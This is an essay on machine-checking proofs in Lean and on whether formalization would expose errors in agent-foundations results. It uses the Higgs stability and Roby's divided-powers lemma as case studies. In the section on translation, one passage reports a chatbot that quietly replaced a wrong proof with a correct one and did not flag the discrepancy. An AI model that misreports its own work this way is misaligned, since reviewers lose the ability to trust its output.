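# Would machine-checking expose errors in the long informal proofs of agent foundations?

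## Proof assistants, agent foundations and the kinds of mathematical error

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers. Most people who work on it are AI alignment researchers. They ask, for instance, what it is reasonable to believe about a mathematical claim before anyone has proved it, or how an agent should act in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe. Their answers are definitions and theorems. Many of the proofs are long appendices to forum posts, and authors have had to correct some of them after posting.

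A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks, step by step, definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. Formalization means rewriting an informal proof until a proof assistant accepts it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* attributes the appeal to a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally verify everything that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A forum appendix usually has no journal behind it, which makes a machine check attractive but doesn't establish how much the check would be worth.

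### How the check works

In Lean, a very small theorem with its proof looks like this:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement that, for every natural number n, n + 0 equals n. The proof comes after it and is a single word here because the equation follows directly from Lean's definition of addition. For harder theorems, users call tactics, which are small programs that search for the next step, for example by splitting a claim into cases or solving an inequality. The tactics assemble a proof object, a complete derivation in a small core language. The manual of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, describes the same process. In both systems a statement is a type, a proof is an object of that type, and checking a proof means confirming that the object has that type.

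The part of the program that does this last job is the kernel. Designers keep it small on purpose, since it is the part that users have to trust. A tactic may be thousands of lines long and full of bugs, and the worst it can normally do is fail to produce a proof object that the kernel accepts. *What is the kernel?*, a page of a guide to Lean's internals, gives the name for this design, the de Bruijn criterion, and points out that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, did so: his checker ran 20% to 50% slower than the original and could verify all of Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics for Lean. Isabelle follows an older plan, which Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* sets beside Lean's. There the program hides the means of making a theorem, and other code can obtain one only by calling a few trusted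 rules of inference. (Lean has had bugs of its own, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates.)

Hardly anyone writing a machine-checked proof starts from the axioms. Authors who need compact sets or integrals import them from Mathlib, along with theorems already proved about them. If the library doesn't cover their subject, they have to build the definitions first.

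When Lean shows blue tick marks beside a theorem, the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Users can leave a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder `sorry`, but a separate command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which also reveals gaps in the earlier results it relies on. The kernel checks only whether the theorem has a valid proof, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes from the question of what the theorem's statement means.

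### A step that a reader passes and a checker refuses

A proof might contain the words "letting n go to infinity under the integral sign". The author knows the limit of a sequence of functions and concludes that their integrals converge to the integral of that limit. Readers often accept this step, and they are usually right to.

Let fₙ equal n on the interval from 0 to 1/n and 0 everywhere else. The region under each fₙ is a rectangle of width 1/n and height n, so every integral equals 1. But for any fixed x > 0, fₙ(x) is 0 once n exceeds 1/x, so the limit function is 0 and its integral is also 0. Swapping the limit and the integral therefore gives 0 instead of the correct value, 1.

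In Lean, an author justifies the swap by applying Mathlib's dominated convergence theorem. The author must supply a single function as the bound, and prove that it has a finite integral and that every function in the sequence stays below it in absolute value almost everywhere. The author must also prove that the functions are measurable and converge almost everywhere. If the author never thought about a bound, Lean reports an unproved goal. No such bound exists for the rectangles, because any function that stays above all of them must grow roughly like 1/x near zero, and the integral of 1/x there is infinite.

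The refusal alone does not show how serious the problem is. If the functions in the proof all stay below 5 on a bounded interval, one extra line fixes it. If the theorem as stated also covers sequences like the rectangles, the statement itself has to be changed or abandoned.

### What agent foundations sets out to prove

Logical induction concerns beliefs about sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory handles these badly. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, as any truth implies any other, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market instead. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which anyone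 may buy or sell a share. A logical inductor sets prices each day so that, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unbounded profits. The paper gives an algorithm that produces a logical inductor, then proves that every logical inductor has many good properties. For example, its beliefs become consistent in the limit, and if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, it comes to give about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. The paper describes the result as theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm wastes resources, and the guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect.

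Infra-Bayesianism addresses a different problem. Each hypothesis of a standard Bayesian agent is a full probability distribution over what it might observe, and the usual guarantees about its learning assume that one of its hypotheses is true. An agent that is part of the world cannot count on this, since the world contains the agent itself and perhaps others more complex than it. Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out their alternative in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, where a hypothesis is a set of distributions. For example, the hypothesis "Every other bit is a 0" contains every distribution that fits the pattern and does not constrain the remaining bits. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value in the worst case, as if an adversary, called Murphy, picked the environment after seeing the policy. Every guarantee is therefore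 a lower bound on what the agent will get. Sets of distributions have long been studied as imprecise probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys. Infra-Bayesianism adds a newer theory of learning and decision based on them. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers this theory from conditions for learnability to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards agents according to what it foresees them choosing.

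### Errors that stop a formal proof

Mathematical writing can contain several kinds of error, with different consequences. A misprint leaves the argument intact, as when a sum runs to n where the author plainly used n − 1. Someone who copies it exactly into Lean will find that a later step fails, but someone who sees what the author meant will type the correct version and leave no record of the misprint. An error's location can matter more than its size. A wrong sign in a proof may not affect the theorem, while the same wrong sign in a definition affects everything built on it. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a system for turning mathematical literature into Lean libraries, accordingly sorts the defects of its sources into those in statements and definitions and those in proofs.

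A repairable gap is a step that is unjustified or wrong as written, but that the author can fix without changing the theorem. The mathematician Terence Tao (2023) records one in a footnote to *A Maclaurin type inequality*. His argument used the quantity ½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)), which is infinite when n = 3 and k = 2 because the denominator is zero. In a post from the time, Tao (2023) explains that Lean required a proof that 0 < n − 3, but he had assumed only n > 2. He fixed the problem by treating the small values of n separately, and the theorem did not change. Tao estimates that he spent perhaps a hundred hours formalizing this short paper. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which presents a tool that shows authors the gaps in their own proofs, acknowledges that most such gaps have no effect on a paper's main conclusions, although people who build such a tool have, if anything, a reason to say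 the opposite.

A theorem with a missing hypothesis is false as stated and becomes true once someone adds the condition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the omission can be with the textbook sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum, so the formal version must also require the set to be nonempty. Authors leave out such conditions because their readers supply them. Sometimes the omission is more substantial. Paul Erdős asked whether certain polynomials take infinitely many values free of high powers, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 problem statements in Lean, reports that repeated attempts to formalize the question revealed several conditions missing from the published wording. One of these conditions excludes every degree that is a power of two.

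A false theorem has a counterexample that no small added condition removes. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n holds from n = 0 to n = 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 41 × 41. It also fails at every positive multiple of 41, so restricting the claim to larger n does not make it true.

Lean cannot accept a finished proof of a false formal statement, provided that its logic is consistent and its kernel works. But the user sees only an unproved goal, which looks the same whether the theorem is false or just hard to prove. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that ran into this problem while formalizing a textbook. They had left one side condition off the end of a long definition, and no earlier check caught it. The problem appeared only when the proof of a later theorem kept failing, and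 the agent working on it could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. Settling such a case requires either a counterexample, which the kernel can check, or a person who looks for the missing condition.

### Errors that pass the check

A misstatement is a correctly proved formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal theorem. Tao (2026) gives an example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. A project needed an inequality containing n^(3/2), but in the Lean version the 3 and the 2 were natural numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so the exponent was 1. AlphaProof, an automated prover from Google DeepMind, quickly proved the wrong inequality. Tao attributes the slip to his own hasty review of a formal statement that an AI coding assistant had drafted. He adds that the project would have caught it eventually, because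 the misstated lemma would have been no use when a later proof needed it. The last theorem in the chain lacks that protection, because nothing further depends on it.

Slips of this sort are common. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its maintainers had fixed 291 statements that failed to match their intended meaning, and traces 252 of them to the translation into Lean. Another 23 came from unstated conventions in the source, 15 from wording that had changed as the literature repeated it, and one from a mathematical error in the source. These are mostly problem statements without formal proofs, and many are famous, so we can infer little from the count about how often research papers are wrong. It does show that translation can introduce errors. One faulty definition required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, including those above its degree, which are zero and therefore even. No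 polynomial satisfies that definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

The remaining kind of error is a mathematical definition that fails to capture the intended idea. An early attempt at infra-Bayesianism used plain sets of environments as hypotheses, but no good rule was found for updating them on evidence. In an example of the problem, an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, and when the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for the two.

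On tails the agent should say "tails", which increases its reward in COPY and does not reduce it in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose it has settled on this and the coin then comes up heads. An agent that updates each environment and ignores the tails branch assigns the values in the first two rows below, so it is indifferent. The last two rows weight the heads branch by its probability of one half and include the expected reward from the tails branch, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

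| After seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads", other branch forgotten | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "tails", other branch forgotten | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "heads", other branch counted | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails", other branch counted | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Only the lower half agrees with the plan the agent would have made before the coin landed, so Diffractor and Vanessa added a number to the hypothesis. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a non-negative measure and b is a number of at least 0. Here, m is the part of the distribution that remains after the observation, and b is the expected reward from the other branch. The a-measure assigns a function f the value m(f) + b. An inframeasure, the theory's counterpart of a measure, is a set of a-measures or, equivalently, the worst-case expectation that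 the set defines. LF-duality is the theorem that establishes this equivalence, and its proof later failed.

A proof assistant would have accepted any correct theorem about the plain sets. The authors noticed the defect because they had written down a property they wanted, agreement between the plan and the later choice, and could not obtain it. Formalizers do the same deliberately when they attach small test theorems to a new definition, though such a test helps only if someone thinks of the property. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 of these theorems.

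When an AI system translates a proof into formal language, even an error that ought to stop the proof can go unnoticed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the argument in Lean, and the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, which verified the theorem but left the written proof wrong. A human formalizer could also correct an error without noticing, so finding such errors depends heavily on the records the translator keeps. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a result in quantum complexity theory, describes a project that opened a note for every suspected discrepancy. Of its 25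 notes, nine were false alarms, thirteen led to repairs in the formalization, and three led to corrections of formal theorem statements.

In the case Tao's footnote describes, machine-checking exposed a real mistake, but nobody had to change their beliefs about the inequality. The question for agent foundations therefore has two parts. Would formalizing the main proofs of infra-Bayesianism and logical induction expose errors, and would those errors change what anyone should believe?

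## Published results in which formalization found an error

Advocates of proof assistants long lacked a good example of a serious published error that formalization had exposed. Chow (2020) recalled in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization* that nobody seemed to have one when the question came up on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list in 2014. By 2020 he could point to two answers on MathOverflow that he found convincing. More cases have appeared since, and the best documented is one of the newest.

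### A stability theorem for two Higgs doublets

The Standard Model of particle physics contains one Higgs doublet, a field whose value at each point is a pair of complex numbers. A popular extension adds a second doublet. A function V, called the potential, gives the energy for any values of the two fields. V must be stable, meaning that it has a lower bound, because otherwise the fields would have no lowest-energy state. V has fourteen real parameters, and the practical question is which values of them make it stable.

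*Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006) contains a concise answer to when the model's potential is stable, and it became a standard reference. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add this result to Physlib, a Lean library for physics, as a routine exercise. He chose the 2006 paper because its mathematical style would make the work easier and an error less likely, and he knew of nothing in the literature that cast doubt on its main result, Theorem 1.

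The first steps of the 2006 argument are correct, and Lean accepts them. The potential has a part that is quadratic in the fields and a part that is quartic. Both depend on the fields only through four real numbers, K₀ to K₃. K₀ is the sum of the squared lengths of the two doublets, so it measures how large the fields are, and the other three always satisfy K₁² + K₂² + K₃² ≤ K₀². Dividing those three by K₀ gives a point k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) in the solid ball of radius 1, and the potential becomes

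V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k),

where J₂ comes from the quadratic part and J₄ from the quartic part. Every point of the ball, combined with every K₀ > 0, corresponds to some pair of doublets. So V is stable exactly when a single number c lies below this expression for all of them at once.

For fixed k, if J₄(k) is positive, the K₀² term dominates as K₀ grows, so V has a lower bound. If J₄(k) is zero, only K₀ J₂(k) remains, which has a lower bound exactly when J₂(k) is not negative. The 2006 paper required that, at every point k of the ball, either J₄(k) is positive, or J₄(k) is zero and J₂(k) is not negative. Tooby-Smith calls this condition C. Every stable potential satisfies it. The paper also claimed the converse, that every potential satisfying condition C is stable. This claim fails because condition C only gives each k its own lower bound, whereas stability needs one bound that holds for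 every k.

In ordinary prose, it is easy to slip from "for every field k there is a bound" to "there is one bound that works for every field k" without noticing. The Lean definition of stability requires a single c that works for every k, so a proof must give c before k is chosen, and Condition C provides no way to construct such a c.

Tooby-Smith's counterexample is a potential with J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only where k₁ = 1, and the only point of the ball with k₁ = 1 is (1, 0, 0), where J₂ is zero too. Condition C therefore holds everywhere. But wherever J₂ is negative and J₄ positive, completing the square in K₀ gives a lowest value of −J₂²/(4J₄), and this can be as low as one likes. Three points on the surface of the ball show what happens on the way to (1, 0, 0):

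| k | J₂ | J₄ | Lowest value of V | Value of K₀ there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.8 | 0.16 | −1 | 2.5 |
| (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.6 | 0.04 | −2.25 | 7.5 |
| (0.96, −0.28, 0) | −0.28 | 0.0016 | −12.25 | 87.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

At a small angle θ from (1, 0, 0) along this path, the lowest value of V is about −1/θ², so V has no lower bound. V is zero at (1, 0, 0) itself, so checking each k separately does not reveal this. In terms of the two doublets Φ₁ and Φ₂, the potential is 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴. Tooby-Smith believes many readers would think it stable, because its quartic part is never negative and its quadratic part is zero wherever the quartic part is.

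Both the theorem and the argument for it are therefore wrong. Strictly, Lean has checked only that condition C does not imply stability. The last step is that Theorem 1 merely reworks condition C. Tooby-Smith left this as an informal observation about the 2006 paper because he thought it was easy to see and not worth formalizing.

The theorem fails only in what the 2006 authors called the marginal case, where J₄ reaches zero somewhere in the ball. If J₄ is positive throughout the ball, it has a positive minimum there, so J₂ cannot be arbitrarily large and one c works for every k. Adding the hypothesis that J₄ is never zero would make the theorem true, but it would also exclude the potentials that the second half of condition C is there to handle. It therefore seems fairer to call this a false theorem, although it fails only in a narrow case.

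Tooby-Smith also proved a replacement condition in Lean. The potential is stable exactly when there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, at every point k of the ball, J₄(k) ≥ 0 and, wherever J₂(k) is negative, J₂(k)² ≤ 4c J₄(k). No such c exists for the counterexample. The new condition is harder to use than the old one, which let a physicist test each k without finding a c. Tooby-Smith believes it is an open question whether anyone can simplify it further.

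He expects little damage to later work. Many authors look only at the quartic part when they discuss stability, and the error does not affect their conclusions. He also does not think it has any major effect on the 2006 paper's results about symmetry breaking and particle masses. These are an expert's expectations, and he did not check the citing papers one by one. The original authors agreed with him and said that a correction would appear, according to Фокус's *Научные исследования по физике содержат ошибки*, a news report that draws on New Scientist.

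### A lemma beneath crystalline cohomology

Crystalline cohomology attaches algebraic invariants to geometric objects defined over number systems in which some prime p equals 0. In calculus, a Taylor series divides xⁿ by n!, but in such a system this division is undefined once n reaches p, because n! then has p as a factor and so equals 0.

Divided powers are the usual way around this. They are functions γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that obey the rules xⁿ/n! would obey if the division were possible. For example, γ₂(x)γ₃(x) must equal 10γ₅(x), because (x²/2!)(x³/3!) = x⁵/12 = 10(x⁵/5!). Mathematicians have to prove that such functions exist where the theory uses them, and the French mathematician Norbert Roby was an early source for these proofs.

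In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir, of Université Paris Cité, was translating this material into Lean. He was contributing to Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic has since formalized by another route, as Xena, in *FLT*, reports. He found that one of Roby's proofs did not work. Roby had failed to copy a symbol on one line, according to a Czech newspaper report, Lidovky.cz's *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu. Naštěstí se dala opravit*, and the omission invalidated the whole proof. The cryptographer Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, a list of mistakes in published proofs, places the error in the proof of Roby's Lemma 8 and adds, from Buzzard's account, that the lemma itself "seems to be false". (Lidovky.cz dates the paper to 1965 and Bernstein to 1976. New Scientist's headline about a 60-year-old proof fits the earlier date.)

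A slip like this could last because a reader who knows roughly where an argument is going can supply a missing symbol without noticing, or carry on without it, as Roby did.

Lemma 8 is probably false, but for the larger theory the error was a repairable gap. Lidovky.cz reports that a somewhat newer proof works and that everything built on Roby's proof should still be correct. The Association for Computing Machinery's summary of the New Scientist story, which Wheeler forwarded to a mailing list on the proof language Metamath, also describes an accidental discovery and a quick repair.

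The repair was quick largely because other people had already worked on the same material. But later publications could also contain errors. Bernstein notes that Buzzard alluded to some in the appendix on this topic in a 1978 book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. Mathematicians also had decades of experience with crystalline cohomology. If its foundations had been badly wrong, some of the many results derived from them would probably have contradicted something known by other means. A young theory with few applications has much less of this kind of evidence for its correctness.

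### Repairs that Isabelle users reported

In 2001 *The Mathematical Gazette* published a one-page note by H. A. S. Ali on a method for obtaining Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that can be the sides of a right-angled triangle. Rodriguez Caballero found a gap in the argument when he tried to formalize it in Isabelle, and he submitted a note to the same journal that filled the gap. The reviewer was interested in how he had found it, so Rodriguez Caballero asked the Isabelle mailing list for other papers whose mistakes had been found only through a proof assistant.

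His message does not describe the faulty step, but he could fill the gap, so the error was repairable. Little other mathematics probably depends on the note. The case drew attention because of the published correction. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied that proof assistants had already exposed many errors, but that this might be the first to result in a published correction in the same journal.

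Manuel Eberl, who has formalized a good deal of mathematics in Isabelle, answered with a harder case, a flawed proof from an economics journal that nobody could easily repair. The eventual solution was to prove a stronger statement, which required a much more complicated proof.

A stronger theorem implies the weaker one, so the original conclusion was true and whatever rested on it still stands. By that measure the economics error is a repairable gap, like the one in Tao's footnote. The term means only that the statement survived, however much work the repair took. Tao's repair took a few lines, while the economist's required a new and longer argument. When the error was discovered, nobody could have been certain that a repair existed, and until someone found the stronger proof, readers had a plausible conclusion without a valid argument for it.

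In a 2020 discussion among Isabelle users, Eberl recalled another case, in which Sébastien Gouëzel found a mistake in a published proof that was not trivial to fix, then wrote a paper with the proof's original author to fix it (Eberl and Chekhov 2020). In the same discussion, Richard Waldinger said he had heard that Natarajan Shankar found holes in Gödel's proof of the incompleteness theorem while checking it by machine. Waldinger added that the theorem is still true. His account is secondhand, but it fits the pattern of the better-attested cases, in which the argument needed work and the conclusion held.

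Eberl also told Paulson and colleagues that formalizing any non-trivial pen-and-paper proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, a claim he called at most a slight exaggeration. Most of these faults are easy to fix, and he thought they usually go unpublished because they are too minor. He wrote that mathematicians don't care much about them and that some will say they are not really mistakes. Even for less trivial mistakes, he put the chance of an author answering a polite email at about 50:50.

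He said something similar in 2020. He could not think of any sizeable result he had formalized without finding at least one such issue, though "genuine" mistakes were much rarer. He expected them to be more common in cutting-edge research than in textbook material, where a faulty proof in one book hardly matters because a hundred others prove the same theorem differently.

These are one formalizer's recollections and include no counts, but he had no obvious reason to understate the faults. He also said that formalizers are extremely pedantic about what makes a proof correct, while most mathematicians accept a proof that conveys the right idea, even if it has a fixable arithmetic slip or a missing case. So two people could read the same record of a formalization and disagree about whether it had found any errors.

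### What the faulty proofs have in common

Length is a poor guide. Ali's argument took a page, and the Higgs theorem fails at a step that fits in one sentence.

The clearest similarity between these errors is an omitted case. The Higgs condition fails only where J₄ reaches zero, and Tao's argument failed only for a few small values of n. Eberl lists missing cases among the problems formalization usually finds. Boundary cases are easy to skip because the reasoning that works everywhere else seems to cover them. In the Higgs problem, the step from separate bounds to a common bound is valid for every potential outside the marginal case, so a physicist could use it for years without getting a wrong answer.

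Unfamiliar definitions can also cause errors, particularly when a new object closely resembles an old one. Someone working with divided powers thinks of xⁿ/n! and carries over habits that the new definition may not support. Buzzard describes missing a slip of this sort in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a 2026 post. He had two chatbots write an exposition of some algebraic geometry he needed for his Fermat project, and he read it through. The company Logos then ran its formalization tool on the document and found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The exposition had described a standard construction wrongly. No published theorem was affected, but Buzzard had missed the error despite being an expert with a strong interest in getting the subject right.

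None of these cases plainly shows another error one might expect, which is citing a lemma outside the conditions under which it holds, as in the exchange of limit and integral described earlier. The nearest evidence is in *Formalizing Chemical Theory Using the Lean Theorem Prover*. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues made explicit every step in the derivations of two classic theories of adsorption, which describe how gas molecules stick to a surface, and found mathematical constraints that nobody had written down. That is close to finding a missing hypothesis, although chemists may have respected the constraints all along without stating them.

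A shortage of expert readers may not fully explain these errors, because the Higgs paper had many readers and the theory that relied on Roby presumably did too. Both lacked readers who worked through the faulty step again. According to Фокус, Tooby-Smith told New Scientist that many physicists are not interested in such fine details and so sometimes miss them. Pure mathematicians can miss them too. Bernstein quotes the late Vladimir Voevodsky's observation that a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments already known to be correct. A citation count shows how many people used a theorem without showing how many of them checked it.

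Many correct proofs also have these features, so the cases above can only suggest where to look for errors first. Testing whether the features predict errors would require formalizing a set of proofs with them and a set without them, then comparing the error rates.

The published cases are also a biased sample, because people write up the striking errors. Eberl says that minor faults go unpublished. Formalizations that find no errors get little attention, and someone who gives up on a proof after weeks of failed attempts may not tell anyone.

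The paper Tooby-Smith formalized was one of the first research-level physics papers anyone had tried to formalize, and he chose it because he expected it to be correct. He draws a worrying inference from this about how common such errors are. The case is more informative than a deliberate search for errors would have been, because he didn't suspect the paper. But one error is consistent with a wide range of error rates. Even if only one paper in twenty contained an error of this size, the first five papers formalized in Lean would include at least one of them about 23% of the time.

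Selection also works in the opposite direction, because formalizing a proof takes months and people tend to pick results that they already believe. In *formal proofs /query*, his contribution to the 2014 discussion, Chow described the dramatic case that sceptics were asking for, in which someone formalizes an accepted proof and finds a major error that nobody can fix, so the problem is open again for a long time. He thought that if all of this had happened, everyone would probably have heard about it. The Higgs theorem comes closest, since it was accepted, widely used and false, but the person who refuted it supplied a correct condition in the same paper.

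Bernstein's list includes worse published errors. One entry is a theorem from a 1999 paper in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, which its author retracted in 2007 with the words "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Another is a 2004 security proof for an encryption scheme that became an international standard. In 2018 the researchers who found the mistake broke the scheme with practical attacks. Neither entry refers to a proof assistant. In the latest and largest entry, the company Axiom Math reports counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups, but the list does not describe how the company found them.

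In the case of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information, people found the serious error and a later formalization found only small ones. The lemma concerns how reliably repeated measurements can tell one quantum state from a set of alternatives. Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a proof in 2010. In 2022 a group that included both of them announced an error in the proof that, as Bernstein quotes them, put "a number of established results" into question. By 2025 Alex Meiburg and two colleagues had formalized the lemma in Lean, and Tooby-Smith cites their work as an example of formalization finding minor imprecisions.

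The errors found by formalization may be mild largely because specialists have usually had years to discover that a theorem is false before anyone formalizes it in Lean. Roby's readers also had a second proof. A proof in a forum appendix may have had neither that scrutiny nor a second proof by the time someone formalizes it, so it could contain worse errors than the published results that people have formalized so far.

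## Formalizations that confirmed the result, and how often errors appear

The largest formalizations so far have all confirmed the theorem. Much of the work went into details that the written proofs left out, and the few faults reported are small.

### Long proofs that held up

A finite group is a finite set with a rule for combining its elements, such as the rotations that leave a regular polygon looking the same. The odd order theorem says that every group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means that it can be broken into commutative pieces. Feit and Thompson's proof filled a whole issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* in 1963, and other group theorists later published a simplified version in two books. In *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues formalized the simplified version in Coq, though in a few places they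 used the 1963 argument instead. The project took six years, and the paper has fifteen authors.

A later formalization in Lean, Ishida's *odd-order* (2026), provides more evidence about the textbooks themselves. It proved the theorem in July 2026 and then covered every numbered result in three textbooks on the subject, though not yet all of their remarks and end-of-chapter problems. It now runs to about 841,000 lines. An audit compared all 775 numbered results with the Lean library, clause by clause, and found each one there at full strength. If the audit is right, none of the 775 is false.

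The textbooks lacked some of the arguments. They rely on the Brauer–Suzuki theorem, but none of them contains a proof of one of its cases. Ishida's project took the proof from another book, and formalizing it required about 29,000 lines of theory that Mathlib didn't have. A group theorist would probably call the gap a missing reference. AI agents wrote nearly all of the code and notes, and Ishida advises readers to stay sceptical about whether each Lean statement matches the one in the book.

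The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres in three-dimensional space is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales proved it in 1998, relying heavily on computer calculations. Formal verification confirmed the result but took more than another decade, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

Maryna Viazovska solved the same problem in dimension 8 in 2016. The densest packing there, E₈, fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had already shown that any function satisfying three conditions gives an upper bound on the density of every packing. Viazovska constructed one that gives a bound equal to the density of E₈, so no packing can be denser.

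Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, describe a project that began in March 2024 and had produced about 20,000 lines of Lean when Gauss, an AI system built by Math, Inc., finished the job in five days. Gauss brought the total to 80,000 lines, later cut to 60,000. The human team had expected to need six more months. In another two weeks Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional case from the original paper, in about 120,000 lines according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. (EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives more than 200,000 lines for dimension 24 alone, but Math, Inc. gives about that number for both dimensions together.)

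Hariharan and colleagues report no error in Viazovska's argument, but they describe places where the Lean proof needed more detail than her paper gives. Her function is built from integrals along paths in the complex plane, and the paper gives only the endpoints. A mathematician has no reason to specify the paths, because the choice doesn't affect the value. The Lean team had to specify them, and chose paths with right-angled corners because Mathlib already had the relevant theorem for rectangles.

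Another step moves a path that touches the real line, where the functions inside the integral are undefined. The step is sound because the path meets the line vertically and the functions tend to zero as the path approaches it. A human reader could easily accept this step without noticing that it needed justification, as with the exchange of limit and integral described earlier.

The dimension 8 formalization doesn't entirely follow Viazovska's written proof. For the two inequalities that complete the argument, the team used a more algebraic proof by Seewoo Lee. They are still working out how closely the code from Gauss follows the proof they had planned. Before announcing the result, the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project confirmed that Gauss had changed none of their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. These checks support the theorem, but they can't establish whether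 every step in the 2016 paper was right. Scientific American reports that Math, Inc.'s systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers, but gives no example. Nobody has published a list of any errors Gauss corrected in this proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem is by far the largest case. Anthropic reports that in 11 days, dozens of copies of its AI model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to do next. Claude followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, and Anthropic mentions no errors in that version.

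People found the serious fault in Wiles's argument long before Claude formalized the theorem. Wiles presented the proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians began checking it intensively. After two months, one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. Experts had relied on the repaired proof for three decades before the formalization.

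A machine check adds little confidence in cases like these. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, calls the sphere-packing formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. He still thinks the project was worthwhile for the understanding and reusable libraries it would produce, and he has worked on formalization himself, co-writing the odd order paper with fourteen others.

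The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he was not completely sure of the proof. The Lean users finished in July 2022 and confirmed the theorem. This case is much closer to the situation in agent foundations than a theorem that earned a Fields Medal, because the author had doubts about a proof that few others had studied.

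### Error rates and what they count

We can't infer much from these successes about how often proofs fail, because experts were already confident in most of the theorems. Measuring an error rate would require choosing papers without regard to their errors and checking them by a method that misses few mistakes. No published count seems to meet both conditions.

The best small sample comes from *Errors in Proofs*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. He went through the 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews mathematical articles after they are published. Bergman read papers unusually carefully. Lamport counted an incorrect statement as an error only if he judged that the author had believed it, which excludes misprints. By that standard, 28 of the papers contained an error. The result was incorrect in 11 of them, and only the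 proof was wrong in the other 17.

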